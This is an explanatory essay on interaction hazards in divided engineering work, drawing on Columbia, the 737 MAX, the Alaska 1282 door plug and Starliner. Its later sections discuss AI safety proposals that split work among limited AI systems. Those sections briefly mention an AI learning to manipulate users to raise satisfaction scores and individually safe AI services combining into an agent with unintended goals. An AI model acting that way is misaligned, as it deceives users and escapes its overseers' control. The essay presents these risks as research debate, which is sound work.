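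The investigators concluded that by Columbia's last flight NASA again had a "silent safety program". They recommended an authority, funded from outside the shuttle program, that would be responsible for the shuttle's technical requirements and decide on every waiver.

In 2003 NASA opened the NASA Engineering and Safety Center, whose engineers run their own tests and analyses of problems in the agency's programs. NASA still lists the center's director among its leaders. By 2006 NASA had created technical authorities for engineering, safety and crew health. A program manager who wants to relax a technical requirement needs the agreement of someone outside the program's chain of command. If they disagree, either can take the dispute as high as the administrator.

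The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which advises NASA and Congress, says technical authority needs independence from cost and schedule pressure, consistent standards, enough resources and lasting support from leaders. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA’s 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk* (2026), the panel worries that staff losses and changes of leadership are weakening NASA's oversight. SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit* reports that NASA is projected to have about 15,000 employees by the end of 2026, the fewest since 1960.

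A 2026 reorganization also raises a question about the independence of NASA's engineers. Amit Kshatriya, NASA's associate administrator, is now also its chief engineer, and the center directors report to him. NASA says the change will protect autonomy in engineering decisions. The officials who run the missions report to the administrator, which keeps Kshatriya at some distance from their schedules. But he now oversees both the centers and the engineers who may need to object to a center's work.

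### What 22 safe flights can show

NASA flew the shuttle 22 more times after Columbia and lost none. Before that it had lost two in 113 flights. If the reforms changed nothing, and each flight carried the same independent risk as before, the chance that all 22 would succeed was:

(1 − 2/113)²² ≈ 0.675

NASA therefore had about a 67 percent chance of a clean record even if safety had not improved. The table gives the chance for other levels of risk.

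| Risk of loss per flight after Columbia | Chance that all 22 flights succeed |
|---|---|
| Double the earlier rate | 45% |
| The earlier rate | 67% |
| Half the earlier rate | 82% |
| A tenth of the earlier rate | 96% |

Someone might start by thinking it equally likely that the reforms had done nothing or had cut the risk to a tenth of its earlier level. After 22 safe flights, that person should be only about 59 percent confident that the reforms had worked. If the reforms had done nothing, a run of safe flights would have to reach 168 before its probability fell below 5 percent.

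Even a long run of successes can mislead. NASA fixed the booster joint after Challenger, and the next 87 shuttle flights succeeded. Columbia was lost on the flight after that, because foam from the external tank had damaged its wing.

NASA's decisions during those 22 flights are better evidence than the outcomes. On the first flight, in July 2005, a piece of foam weighing nearly a pound came off a part of the tank that engineers had examined and decided to leave alone. It missed the orbiter. After two years of work, NASA still couldn't predict how the tank would shed foam. But new cameras recorded the loss, and managers stopped flights for almost a year instead of assigning an "action" with a distant deadline. Crews also began inspecting the heat shield in orbit, so they could find a hole even if nobody had predicted one.

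In June 2006 the chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and O'Connor, who had returned as head of safety, formally recommended against the next launch because they wanted NASA to redesign other foam ramps first. Administrator Michael Griffin overruled them. They did not appeal, because the crew could have waited on the space station for rescue. The shuttle landed safely, though that doesn't settle who was right. Griffin had heard their objection in person and took responsibility for the decision, whereas in 1986 nobody told the top officials about Thiokol's objection.

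The US Navy has a longer record with a similar separation of powers. After the submarine Thresher sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard, the Navy created SUBSAFE, a program covering the parts that keep water out of the hull and let a flooding submarine surface. A program manager can choose only among options that an independent technical authority accepts, and safety staff must also agree. Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat, about one every three years. Since then it has lost one at sea, the Scorpion in 1968, which was not SUBSAFE-certified.

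That difference is too large to be luck, though submarines also improved in other ways during the same period. The shuttle was also a harder problem, because SUBSAFE covers a deliberately narrow set of parts on vessels that the Navy builds in series.

### The new MCAS and the 2020 law

The revised MCAS stays off if the two angle-of-attack sensors disagree. It can push the nose down only once each time the angle of attack rises too high, and only as far as the pilots can counter with the elevator. The sensors disagreed widely on both fatal flights, so this version would probably not have activated on either.

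In the review that led to these changes, Boeing and the FAA reexamined the safety analysis of MCAS as a whole and found a previously unidentified, extremely unlikely fault in the flight control computers that could move the stabilizer. If it had occurred, the aircraft's survival would have depended on how quickly the pilots reacted. Boeing made the two computers monitor each other so that they can shut down a false command without the pilots having to act.

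The FAA's review of the MAX is good evidence that examining a whole function can reveal dangers that separate reviews miss. But it took FAA staff more than 60,000 hours, or about 30 years of work for one person, and no regulator could spend that much time on every function of every aircraft.

The review also missed a hazard in how two other parts of the MAX interacted. The engine anti-ice system could overheat the composite inlet around it even when working normally. In August 2023 the FAA ordered pilots to limit use of the system in dry air to five minutes, because the heat from longer use could damage the inlet, and pieces might break off and hit the fuselage.

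In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can operate important flight controls without a command from the crew. MCAS closely fits that description. The act also gave the FAA more control over who serves in a manufacturer's certification unit. It directed the agency to work toward evaluating design changes at the level of the whole aircraft, and to require realistic assumptions about how fast pilots respond.

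In August 2024 the FAA issued a rule that sets common standards for safety assessments across an aircraft's systems. The rule focuses on latent failures, which nobody notices until something else breaks. Manufacturers must, where practical, eliminate any latent failure that would leave an aircraft one failure away from catastrophe. The rule also requires systems to warn crews in time to act and designers to minimize the chance of crew errors.

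This rule might not have caught MCAS even if it had existed in 2016. Its strictest provisions apply to failures that someone has classified as catastrophic, and Boeing had not classified a false activation in normal flight that way because of its assumptions about pilots. Those assumptions therefore matter more than the calculations based on them. In 2019 the NTSB recommended that manufacturers consider all the alarms a fault might cause, and that the FAA develop better ways to check assumptions about crews. Checking them requires experiments with ordinary pilots, which a regulation can't replace.

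It is too early to judge the law by its results, since airliners take many years to develop and no new American model has gone from initial design to service under it. In February 2024, an expert panel created under the law reported that Boeing had reorganized its certification unit in a way that reduced managers' opportunities to interfere, but that senior managers and other employees still had very different views of the company's safety culture.

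### How STPA works

Nancy Leveson, an engineering professor at MIT, argues that interaction hazards cause many accidents, and she developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find them. Analysts using it look for commands that would be unsafe in some circumstances, whether or not anything has broken. There are four steps:

1. Decide which losses to prevent and which conditions could lead to them. For the MAX, one loss is the death of the people aboard, and one dangerous condition is a nose-down attitude that the crew cannot correct.
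2. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what controls each process and what information comes back. MCAS and the pilots both command the stabilizer. MCAS learns about the aircraft from the angle-of-attack sensor, and the pilots learn about it from their displays, the feel of the column and the turning trim wheel. The drawing can also include mechanics, Boeing and the FAA.
3. For each command, list the ways in which it could be unsafe.
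4. Work out why each of these might happen, and write requirements that would prevent it.

The third step uses four standard questions, and the table applies them to MCAS's nose-down command.

| Question | Unsafe case |
|---|---|
| What if the command doesn't come when needed? | The aircraft nears a stall and MCAS does nothing |
| What if it comes when it shouldn't? | MCAS pushes the nose down in a normal climb |
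| What if it comes too early, too late or in the wrong order? | MCAS pushes again before the pilots have undone the last movement |
| What if it stops too soon or lasts too long? | MCAS moves the stabilizer so far that the elevator can't compensate |

In the fourth step, analysts ask why MCAS would push the nose down in a normal climb. A bird might have broken the sensor, or a repair shop might have miscalibrated it. They analyze the pilots in the same way, asking why a crew might not switch off the trim motor. The crew might never have heard of MCAS, or the stick shaker and conflicting speed readings might make them suspect a different problem. The resulting requirements would include comparing the sensors, preventing repeated activation and limiting how far MCAS can move the stabilizer, all of which Boeing added after the crashes.

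A method can easily produce the right answers when the analyst already has the accident report. Boeing's engineers did consider a false activation, but STPA might have helped because analysts using it must write down how the crew would recognize the problem, and cannot set a scenario aside by calculating that it is rare. A manager could still have read the scenario and decided that pilots would cope.

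### Does STPA find more than older methods?

Most engineers use older techniques. In fault tree analysis, they start from an accident and work backwards to the combinations of failures that could cause it. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the method Boeing was left with on the shuttle, they work component by component.

Asim Abdulkhaleq and Stefan Wagner compared all three in a 2015 experiment. They had 21 students analyze a train door controller, an anti-lock brake and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. These beginners identified a larger number of distinct software safety requirements with STPA, but took longer.

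In a 2019 case study, Sardar Muhammad Sulaman and colleagues applied STPA and FMEA to the same collision-avoidance system for cars, with broadly similar results. They identified more component failures with FMEA and more software errors with STPA, but found hazards from interactions with both. Evidently, a careful analyst can follow an effect across an interface even when using a component-by-component method.

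Leveson also describes a trial by the Electric Power Research Institute, a research body for utilities. Its analysts used several methods on a nuclear plant's control system without knowing that the plant had had an accident. By her account, only the STPA team found the scenario that had occurred. She also reports that an STPA analysis found many ways the US missile defense system could launch an interceptor by accident, and that the program spent six months fixing the problems.

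The trial is more persuasive than most of this evidence because the analysts didn't know the answer, but both accounts come from the method's inventor. The studies also count hazards identified on paper, many of which may be trivial, and researchers have not shown that companies using STPA have fewer accidents. STPA therefore seems worth using alongside FMEA, especially for software, but someone with authority still has to act on what it finds.

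### High-reliability organizations

From the mid-1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and their colleagues at Berkeley studied organizations that did dangerous work with surprisingly few accidents. They spent time on aircraft carriers, in air traffic control and at a nuclear power plant. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later described the habits these organizations shared. Their staff treat small failures as signs of larger ones, distrust simple explanations and keep track of what is happening in daily operations. They prepare to recover from surprises and, in an emergency, let whoever knows most decide, regardless of rank.

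In one well-known story, a sailor on a carrier reported losing a tool on the flight deck, where a jet engine might have sucked it in. The commander diverted the aircraft due to land and had the crew search the deck. The next day he publicly praised the sailor. Rodney Rocha had no such reason to expect praise when he decided not to send his e-mail about Columbia.

Outside these case studies, some of the best evidence comes from hospitals. In 2007 Timothy Vogus and Sutcliffe published a survey of 1,685 nurses in 125 hospital units. Units where nurses reported more of these habits had fewer medication errors and patient falls over the following six months. This is only a correlation, and good staffing may explain both the better habits and the fewer errors.

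Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, tested the theory on a harder case, the US nuclear forces, in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He found a long series of close calls in declassified records, even though the forces seemed to have everything the Berkeley researchers recommended, including money, discipline, constant training and many backups. The forces had never had an accidental nuclear explosion.

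In one of his examples, the Air Force kept a nuclear-armed bomber flying near its early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland as a backup, so that the crew could report whether an attack had destroyed the radar. In January 1968 the bomber caught fire and crashed a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs aboard. If it had hit the radar, commanders would have lost contact with both the radar and the bomber, as they would have expected in a Soviet attack.

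Sagan objected that backups make a system more complicated and often fail together, and that people take less care when they think someone else is also checking. He also doubted that such organizations learn well from accidents, because the people who report on accidents have careers to protect. La Porte and Rochlin replied that they had never said these habits guarantee safety.

The two sides partly disagree about what a clean record means. Admirers of the nuclear forces could credit good management, while Sagan thought a good deal of it was luck. As with the 22 shuttle flights, the record alone can't show who is right. The carrier is also a doubtful model for NASA because its crew gets much more practice. A carrier can launch and land more than a hundred aircraft in a day, so its crew quickly learns from small mistakes, whereas the shuttle never flew more than nine times in a year.

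### The door plug

On January 5, 2024, a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX 9 as Alaska Airlines flight 1282 climbed away from Portland, Oregon. The panel, called a door plug, fills an opening where some airlines have an emergency exit. Eight people had minor injuries. According to NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025), all four bolts that should have kept the plug from sliding upward were missing when Boeing delivered the aircraft. The investigators reconstructed most of what had happened at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington:

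1. On September 1, 2023, Boeing's staff recorded a problem with five rivets next to the plug. A supplier to Spirit AeroSystems, which made the fuselage, had installed them, so Spirit's workers had to replace them.
2. To give them access, Boeing's door team had to open the plug, which meant taking out the bolts. Boeing's rules called for a removal record, a document listing the steps for putting everything back and requiring an inspection.
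3. On September 17 a senior manager told the door manager that someone would have to write this record first. The one door-team member with experience of opening a plug was on leave for the next two days.
4. Someone had opened the plug by the next morning without creating a record.
5. During the second shift on September 19, someone closed it without the bolts. Nobody from the door team was on duty.
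6. An inspector then approved the area for insulation after checking only the jobs on record, such as the rivets. The insulation hid the place where the bolts should have been.

No one the investigators spoke to said they knew who had opened or closed the plug.

Anyone who looked at the plug and knew what belonged there could have seen that the bolts were missing, so this was not an interaction hazard. But the knowledge was fragmented, because whoever opened the plug must have known that the bolts were out, while the inspector had no removal record, the document Boeing used to pass that information from one team to another.

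Boeing had plenty of warning that its procedure for these records worked badly. The instructions were more than 50 pages long and listed more exceptions than cases requiring a record. Boeing had substantively revised them 11 times in ten years, and they had figured in 16 compliance cases with the FAA since 2018. Yet FAA inspectors did not cite them in any of the 68 alleged violations they recorded at Renton in the year to September 2023. The NTSB blamed Boeing's training, guidance and oversight, and said the FAA's auditing had contributed. The FAA knew about the individual cases but could not reliably detect patterns in them with its audit-planning systems.

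The earlier crashes also contributed indirectly. While regulators kept the MAX grounded, Boeing cut production and lost workers, and the pandemic made the losses worse. In 2022 Boeing hired many people with no manufacturing experience, without formally assessing the risk. Few of them would have had a chance to learn about door plugs. Between 2022 and September 2023, Renton was producing at least 30 aircraft a month, but Boeing had records of workers opening or removing plugs on only six aircraft, about one in a hundred.

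The 2020 reforms mostly concerned how designs are approved, but this mistake happened in the factory. Boeing was still developing a voluntary safety management system, a company-wide process for finding and reducing risks. Such a system might have addressed the mistake. In 2024 the FAA made these systems mandatory for large aircraft manufacturers and gave the companies about three years to comply.

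Boeing and Spirit have also designed a physical safeguard that will prevent workers from installing the cabin sidewall unless a second set of devices is holding the plug in place. Removed bolts will hang visibly from cords. Boeing expected to start fitting the changes to new aircraft in 2026. The safeguard will probably work better than revising the instructions a twelfth time, because the sidewall won't fit over an unsecured plug even if the worker has never heard of the removal record.

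### Starliner

Starliner carried Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams toward the International Space Station in June 2024. As it approached, five thrusters shut down, and for a time the crew could not fully control the spacecraft. Controllers recovered four of the thrusters, and the spacecraft docked. NASA brought the capsule back empty that September, and the astronauts came home in a SpaceX capsule in March 2025. In February 2026 NASA classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, and released the findings of an independent investigation.

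Starliner's computer stopped using the thrusters, which had not broken, because pressure in their combustion chambers fell below a limit in the software. Emily B (2026) explains in *Starliner to Return to Flight by January, Fly Crew in 2028* that heat turned part of the oxidizer to vapor before it reached the chambers. The heat also worsened a defect that let valve seals swell and block the flow. SpaceQ's *Starliner report investigation reveals thruster flaws and schedule pressure* (2026) quotes the investigators, who also listed the demands of the guidance software as a factor, since frequent firing produces heat.

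This was an interaction hazard made worse by a bad part, and partly a failure of integration. According to The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026), investigators identified three root causes, one of which was inadequate systems engineering and integration at Boeing, which left the thrusters operating outside the range for which they had qualified. Boeing also discovered only shortly before launch that the propulsion system lacked some of the backups it needed for leaving orbit, a flaw that dated from early development. SpaceQ reports that the safety advisory panel noted the program had lacked a true "iron bird", a ground rig for running the real hardware and software together.

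But tests before Starliner's first uncrewed flight, in 2019, had already suggested that the thrusters might get hotter than their qualification allowed. Thrusters failed on that flight, and three more failed on the second, in 2022. According to Aerospace America, Jared Isaacman, who now runs NASA, told reporters that earlier investigations had often stopped before reaching the real cause or had accepted a failure as unexplained. NASA had accepted the thruster risk for the crewed flight without resolving the heat problem, which fits what Vaughan called normalization of deviance.

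The investigators also identified as root causes NASA's hands-off contract, which left the agency knowing too little about the spacecraft, and its wish to have two companies able to fly crews. Once Starliner was in orbit, some people felt that NASA had to show it was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show it was safe. The same reversal had occurred with Challenger. One person told the investigators that opposing the program's view was like "pushing a rock uphill".

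NASA's technical authorities and its Engineering and Safety Center had existed for well over a decade, but they did not prevent Starliner from launching with astronauts aboard. The decision to bring it home empty was better than NASA's decisions during Columbia's last flight, because this time managers acted on doubts that nobody could prove. They also had an easier choice, since the astronauts could wait on the space station for another company's spacecraft.

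Starliner's next flight, planned for January 2027, will carry cargo but no crew. Boeing has added thermal barriers, parts that draw heat away from the thrusters, and software that fires the thrusters less often. Emily B reports that these changes lowered thruster temperatures by around 100°F in ground tests. Boeing is also redesigning the valve. Fortune's *NASA will try again with Boeing's space capsule after an earlier mission* (2026) reports that such safety work will delay crewed Starliner flights until 2028.

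## When is it safe to split work into parts and check each part?

NASA and Boeing still divide their work after these reforms, because no one person could design a spacecraft or an airliner. Divided work usually goes well. Carmakers and software companies check most parts separately, and computer scientists have worked out the conditions under which such checks prove that the whole is safe. The shuttle and the 737 MAX did not meet those conditions. They also matter for several proposals to make powerful AI safe by splitting large jobs among many limited AI systems.

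### Counting the interfaces

In a system of n parts, each part could affect n − 1 others. Multiplying n by n − 1 counts every pair twice, so the number of possible pairs is:

n(n − 1) ÷ 2

Going from 10 parts to 100 therefore multiplies the number of pairs by 110, from 45 to 4,950. Some hazards involve three parts at once. The boiler in the earlier example becomes dangerous only when the fan is running and the windows are shut. Going from 10 parts to 100 increases the number of groups of three from 120 to 161,700.

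Nobody could test every combination of parts, but most parts barely affect each other. In a Pratt & Whitney jet engine, experts identified interfaces between components in 569 of 2,862 possible places, or 20 percent, counting each pair in both directions. The economist Herbert Simon called a system "nearly decomposable" if its parts affect each other much less than the pieces inside each part affect one another.

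Designers can make it safer to check parts separately by limiting how the parts connect. A company that makes toasters doesn't have to know anything about lamps, because both plug into a standard socket. Checking 100 appliances against the socket takes 100 checks, while checking every pair of appliances would take 4,950. But two 1,500-watt heaters on the same 15-amp American circuit draw 25 amps together, although each is fine by itself. Electricians install a circuit breaker, which measures the total current and cuts it off if it gets too high. The breaker can detect the overload without any information about the appliances, because someone worked out in advance what to measure.

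Controls that look separate may affect the same thing. In *Interfaces as a Scarce Resource*, the AI safety researcher John Wentworth retells a story by the designer Don Norman about an old refrigerator. It had one control for the freezer and another for the fresh food, so Norman assumed he could set each compartment separately. But it had only one cooling unit, and either control could change the temperature in both compartments.

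### Perrow's normal accidents

Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that people can never remove all the dangerous interactions from some systems. These systems are complex, so faults can combine in ways the operators didn't expect and can't quickly understand. They are also tightly coupled, with so little slack that trouble spreads before anyone can stop it. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a cancelled lecture rarely affects the rest of the campus. A nuclear power plant is both complex and tightly coupled. Perrow called its accidents "normal" because they follow from how the plant is built, even if they are rare.

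His main example was the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, in which each fault was fairly ordinary. The pumps supplying water to the plant's steam generators stopped. Backup pumps started, but maintenance workers had left their valves closed. Pressure rose in the reactor, and a relief valve opened and then stuck open. A control room light seemed to show that the relief valve had closed, but it indicated only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted.

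The Columbia Accident Investigation Board took a similar view of the shuttle and added that the complex organizations running such systems also fail in unexpected ways.

Perrow thought that organizations could not solve this problem through better management. Operators of a complex system need freedom to work out what is happening, but a tightly coupled system needs central control so that everyone responds at once in a prescribed way. He thought an organization could not do both, and concluded that society should give up nuclear power.

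The main objection to Perrow's theory is that it is hard to test. He gave no way to measure complexity or coupling, as the sociologist Andrew Hopkins pointed out, so it is easy to decide after an accident that the system had too much of both. The theory also covers few accidents, and Perrow himself classed Challenger as the failure of a component. Even if an accident is bound to happen, it could happen next year or in ten thousand years. Airliners are complex and leave crews little time, yet the Joint Authorities Technical Review put the worldwide average over five years at one fatal crash in every 2.5 to 3 million flights. Perrow gives good reasons to look for unexpected interactions, but not to assume that every search for them will fail.

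### Promises that depend on other promises

Software engineers sometimes prove mathematically that a program or a computer chip can't do something dangerous. Proving this for a whole system at once is often impractical. If a system has ten parts with 100 possible states each, an engineer who studies the parts one by one has only 1,000 states to check, but the whole system has 100 billion billion possible combinations.

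Assume-guarantee reasoning avoids most of this work. Each part makes a promise that holds only if other parts keep theirs. Take a small heating system:

- The heater keeps the water below 60°C, provided that at least five liters flow through it each minute.
- The pump moves at least five liters a minute, provided that its supply stays above 200 volts.
- The power supply stays above 200 volts.

Anyone who accepts these three statements can conclude that the water stays below 60°C, without knowing how the heater works. In general, if one part guarantees G whenever A is true, and another part guarantees A, then the two together guarantee G.

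Checking each part separately is enough to prove the whole system safe if:

- each part keeps its promise whenever its assumptions are true;
- some other part's promise, or a tested fact about the surroundings, covers every assumption;
- the promises don't merely support each other in a circle;
- the promises together rule out the disaster;
- the parts affect each other only in ways that the promises mention.

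Someone still has to compare the promises with the assumptions. But if the promises are well written, this integration is fairly clerical, because the person doing it can ignore what goes on inside each part.

The last condition is the hardest to meet, because parts can affect each other in ways that no one thought to mention. In 2018 researchers revealed an attack called Spectre that worked on most modern processors. The processors were supposed to keep one program from reading another's data, and by their specifications they did. But the specifications guaranteed nothing about timing, and a program could sometimes infer another's data by measuring how long the processor took to fetch things from memory.

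### How the promises fail

An assumption can be so obvious to the people making it that they don't tell anyone else. In June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds after launch. It used guidance software from the slower Ariane 4. At one step, the software converted a value related to the rocket's horizontal speed into a format that could not hold a number above 32,767. The programmers had not protected this step because the value could never get that high on the Ariane 4. On the Ariane 5 it did, and the guidance unit shut down. The software had worked for years, and tests against the Ariane 4's requirements would have found nothing wrong.

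Promises can also be circular. Suppose the pump in the heating system melts if the water gets too hot. The pump's engineers promise enough flow if the water stays cool, and the heater's engineers promise cool water if there is enough flow. Both promises hold even when the pump has melted and the water is boiling, so they don't prove that the system is safe. Engineers can fix this by adding time to the argument. If the system starts with cool water and a running pump, and each part is promised to work for the next second as long as the other has worked until now, then both parts will keep working.

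Sometimes the requirements for the parts fit together correctly, but a part stops meeting one of them. This happened with the shuttle. NASA's debris requirements for the tank and the heat shield were consistent, but the tank violated its requirement on the first flight. After that, meeting the heat shield's requirement no longer showed that the orbiter was safe. NASA had no rule requiring someone to reassess how much debris the heat shield could take when the tank shed debris.

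MCAS depended on pilots reacting within four seconds. Boeing assumed they would, but airline pilots had not agreed to this, and most had never heard of MCAS before the Lion Air crash.

Boeing and the FAA also made two nearly circular judgments, each of which looked reasonable if the other was sound. Boeing's hazard rating assumed that pilots would cope with MCAS using the training they had. The FAA's training group decided how much training pilots needed on the assumption that the aircraft's systems would not change significantly.

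The original safety analysis still covered only fast turns after Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that regulators count the pilots and the maintenance crew as part of the aircraft when they assess a change. Under that approach, someone would have had to test the assumption that pilots would respond within four seconds, as they would any other claim about part of the system.

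A large project has so many assumptions that some are almost certain to be wrong. If engineers make 10,000 of them and each is 99.9 percent likely to be true, about ten will be false. Listing each assumption and who relies on it would help a lot, because those people could then redo their work if it turned out to be false.

### Proposals to divide work among limited AI systems

AI developers face a version of this problem because some jobs are too big for any person to judge the result. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, gave the examples of making economic policy and managing the security of a large computer network. Developers could train an AI to maximize something easier to measure, such as how satisfied users say they are, but it might then learn to manipulate the users. The three researchers proposed a method called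 iterated amplification:

1. A person receives a hard question, such as which of two transit systems a city should build.
2. The person splits it into smaller questions about cost, usefulness and risk, and gives each one to a copy of the AI.
3. The person combines the copies' answers into one.
4. The developers train the AI to give that combined answer by itself.
5. They start again with the improved AI, whose copies can now handle harder questions.

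If this works, the AI ends up approximating an enormous team of copies of the person. Christiano and colleagues hoped it would also learn the person's values, because when the person combines the answers to choose a transit system, they decide which risks are acceptable and whose needs matter most.

Iterated amplification uses divided work to train an AI, but the developers discard the team once training is over. The finished AI can answer in its own way and may treat the problem as a whole. The researchers tried the method on five small computational problems, such as finding the shortest path through a network. They used a program instead of a person to split up the problems, and acknowledged that these tests could not show whether people can split up interesting real-world tasks.

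Ought, a research nonprofit, studied the division of thinking more directly in its *Factored Cognition* project. It asked whether people could solve hard problems by combining small contributions from "individual agents who don't know the big picture". In Ought's thought experiment, someone has 15 minutes to answer a question and 100 very fast copies of themselves to help. If each copy has 100 copies of its own, the group has 10,101 members and about 2,500 hours of thinking time, more than a year of full-time work.

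Ought argued that splitting work into parts was safer because people could supervise the reasoning as well as the result. A math teacher who sees only a student's final answer can't tell whether the student understood the problem, guessed or copied. Ought's tutorial on *Factored Cognition* contrasts systems that people supervise step by step with systems they judge only by the final result.

Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed keeping the parts permanently separate. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he imagined a large collection of AI services, each with a limited task, that together could do almost anything. To design a machine, one service would discuss with people what they wanted, and another would turn this into technical specifications. Others would generate, simulate and score designs, and people would review the results. Drexler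 later extended the idea to large language models in *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 Years*.

Drexler expected this to be safer than one all-purpose AI because none of the services would have the job of improving itself or changing the world at large. He also expected that developers would tend to weed out services that did anything besides their task, since the extra activity would make them less efficient. But he warned that individually safe services might together behave like a single agent with goals nobody intended, and said that researchers needed to study how to prevent this.

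### Does someone have to understand the whole?

Interaction hazards suggest an objection to all three proposals:

1. Some dangers exist only in a combination of parts.
2. Each worker sees only its own part.
3. Each check covers only one worker's output.
4. The checks can therefore miss a danger in the combination, unless an integrator examines the combination itself.
5. The integrator has to understand how the whole job fits together.
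6. If the job is too big for any person to understand, the integrator has to be a very powerful AI, which is what the proposal was supposed to avoid.

Nate Soares, who led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made a similar argument against Drexler's services. He expected that dividing an AI into services would either leave out what makes intelligence powerful or put so much of it into one service that the whole safety problem would reappear in that service.

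The Columbia disaster is good evidence that some dangers exist only in the combination of parts. But developers can change how much each worker sees and how much each check covers, so the premises that both are limited to a single part are true only of some designs. The weakest step in the argument is the claim that the integrator has to understand everything. A circuit breaker prevents overloads by responding to the total current, whatever appliances are drawing it. Similarly, an engineer can compare what each part is guaranteed to do with what the other parts assume about it, without understanding everything about how they work.

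Somebody does have to foresee how the parts could affect each other, or no one will know which promises to ask for. Electricians can rely on a simple breaker because they have more than a century of experience with overloaded wires. People would have much less experience if they asked AI systems to design a new kind of organism or a more powerful AI. Hazard analysis methods such as STPA can help people foresee interactions, but may not find them all. The objection is therefore strongest for unfamiliar work, which is also where people would most want help from a powerful AI.

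Another answer is to divide the integration too. If a job has a million parts and each integrator can combine ten reports into one, the job needs six layers and 111,111 integrators, none of whom has to understand very much. But for about 90 percent of the pairs of parts, only the integrator at the top receives information about both, and by then each report has been summarized five times. This works if distant parts hardly affect each other. Otherwise, the summaries will probably leave out whatever would have revealed the danger, as they did with the O-rings.

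Even if a powerful integrator is necessary, it might still be safe. Drexler's model includes services that coordinate other services, and he argued that a system can have broad knowledge of the world and still do only a narrow task. For example, a translation program may need some medical knowledge to translate a medical textbook, but that knowledge doesn't give it the goal of practicing medicine.

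Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute that Soares led, thinks limiting what powerful systems can do will be much harder than this. In *AGI Ruin*, he argued that methods good enough to solve the problems people care about will also solve problems people would rather leave unsolved, just as a system that can drive red cars can also drive blue ones. He also thinks harmless systems will be too weak to matter, because someone has to use AI to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one, and he doesn't believe any weak system could do that.

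Drexler and Yudkowsky disagree mainly about whether developers can give a system broad knowledge without also giving it broad and dangerous abilities. None of the three disasters can settle this. NASA, for example, had no reason to fear an integrator who understood the whole shuttle and would have welcomed one.

### Do well-meaning workers make a safe organization?

In a 2018 exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky argued that a group of well-meaning agents can still do harm. He cited the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment in which someone in a room who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following written rules. The room produces sensible Chinese, but the person inside can't even use it to order the dinner he wants. Yudkowsky imagined a bureaucracy of workers who each spend a day passing messages they only partly understand. Their good intentions can affect only what they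 understand, so those intentions won't stop the bureaucracy from designing a weapon if none of the workers could recognize it as one.

Christiano replied that he didn't assume good parts would automatically make a good whole. He thought that AI systems become dangerous through particular kinds of optimization, such as searching for whatever will win people's approval. He therefore wanted to start with agents that don't optimize in these ways and combine them without introducing such optimization. He agreed that even well-meaning agents could carry out a dangerous plan together, and that his approach would then have failed. The two men also disagreed about how much difficult thinking people can break into small pieces, which Christiano hoped experiments would settle.

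Wentworth is skeptical that people can safely split work into parts and check each part. In *Coordination as a Scarce Resource*, he describes a car dealership where the marketing staff advertise particular cars and the salespeople don't know which ones. The two groups sit apart and rarely talk, though neither is hiding anything. Even if marketing shared its list, someone would have to put it into a form that the salespeople could use.

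In a 2022 essay, Wentworth applied this to proposals like iterated amplification. He argued that most bureaucrats are decent people trying to help, so replacing them with AI workers who are also trying to help would not solve much. He cited an experiment by Ought in which people each worked on a programming puzzle for a few minutes, then passed their notes to the next person. A participant told him that people spent most of their time catching up and repeating each other's work, until someone ignored the notes and solved the whole puzzle alone. An engineer who commented on the essay said that colleagues on his projects constantly had to explain things to each other, because the best fix for a laser problem might be to change the software.

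Wentworth also described a danger that could arise even if every worker is honest. In a huge team, some workers will wrongly decide that the person at the top urgently needs to hear something. If each layer passes on whatever it finds most convincing, the messages that reach the top may be the most persuasive rather than the most accurate.

Several researchers defended dividing the work. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who had doubts about these proposals, pointed out that economists usually attribute waste in organizations to people's conflicting interests, which copies of one AI might not have. Wentworth answered that at startups where he had worked, about 20 people basically wanted the same thing and still had plenty of trouble coordinating. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, said he had expected the puzzle experiment to fail because the turns were so short, and would have been more hopeful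 about half-hour turns. He added that developers could work out an elaborate way of cooperating once and give it to every copy, whereas a company has to train each employee.

Wentworth accepts that people divide some work well, as on production lines and in competitive markets. But he thinks that making AI safe this way would require dividing nearly every problem that comes up, and that a single problem nobody can divide might ruin the plan.

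Christiano and colleagues set a much lower standard. The copies can work one after another and needn't be efficient. If ten of them do even 10 percent better than one, the developers can still use their answers for training. This is a good reply to the objection that divided teams are wasteful, but it does little to show that they are safe. NASA and its contractors lost Columbia even though together they could do far more than any single engineer.

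### How AI workers differ from employees

In the three disasters, people failed to combine what they knew, and some of the reasons for this don't apply to AI. The table compares a large firm with a team of copies of one AI model.

| | Large firm | Team of AI copies | Risk of missing a combined danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | People can't read every report, so they rely on summaries | Each worker can read much more, if the developers allow it | Lower |
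| Careers | People may keep quiet to protect their jobs | Workers have no careers, though training may reward them for agreeing | Probably lower |
| Experience | Know-how can be lost when people leave or work moves elsewhere | Developers can give every copy what any of them has learned | Lower |
| Speed | Work takes months, so people have time to notice problems | Workers may finish and act within minutes | Higher, if nobody builds in pauses |
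| Blind spots | People with different training make different mistakes | Copies tend to make the same mistakes | Higher |
| Unforeseen interactions | Someone has to think of them | Someone has to think of them | About the same |

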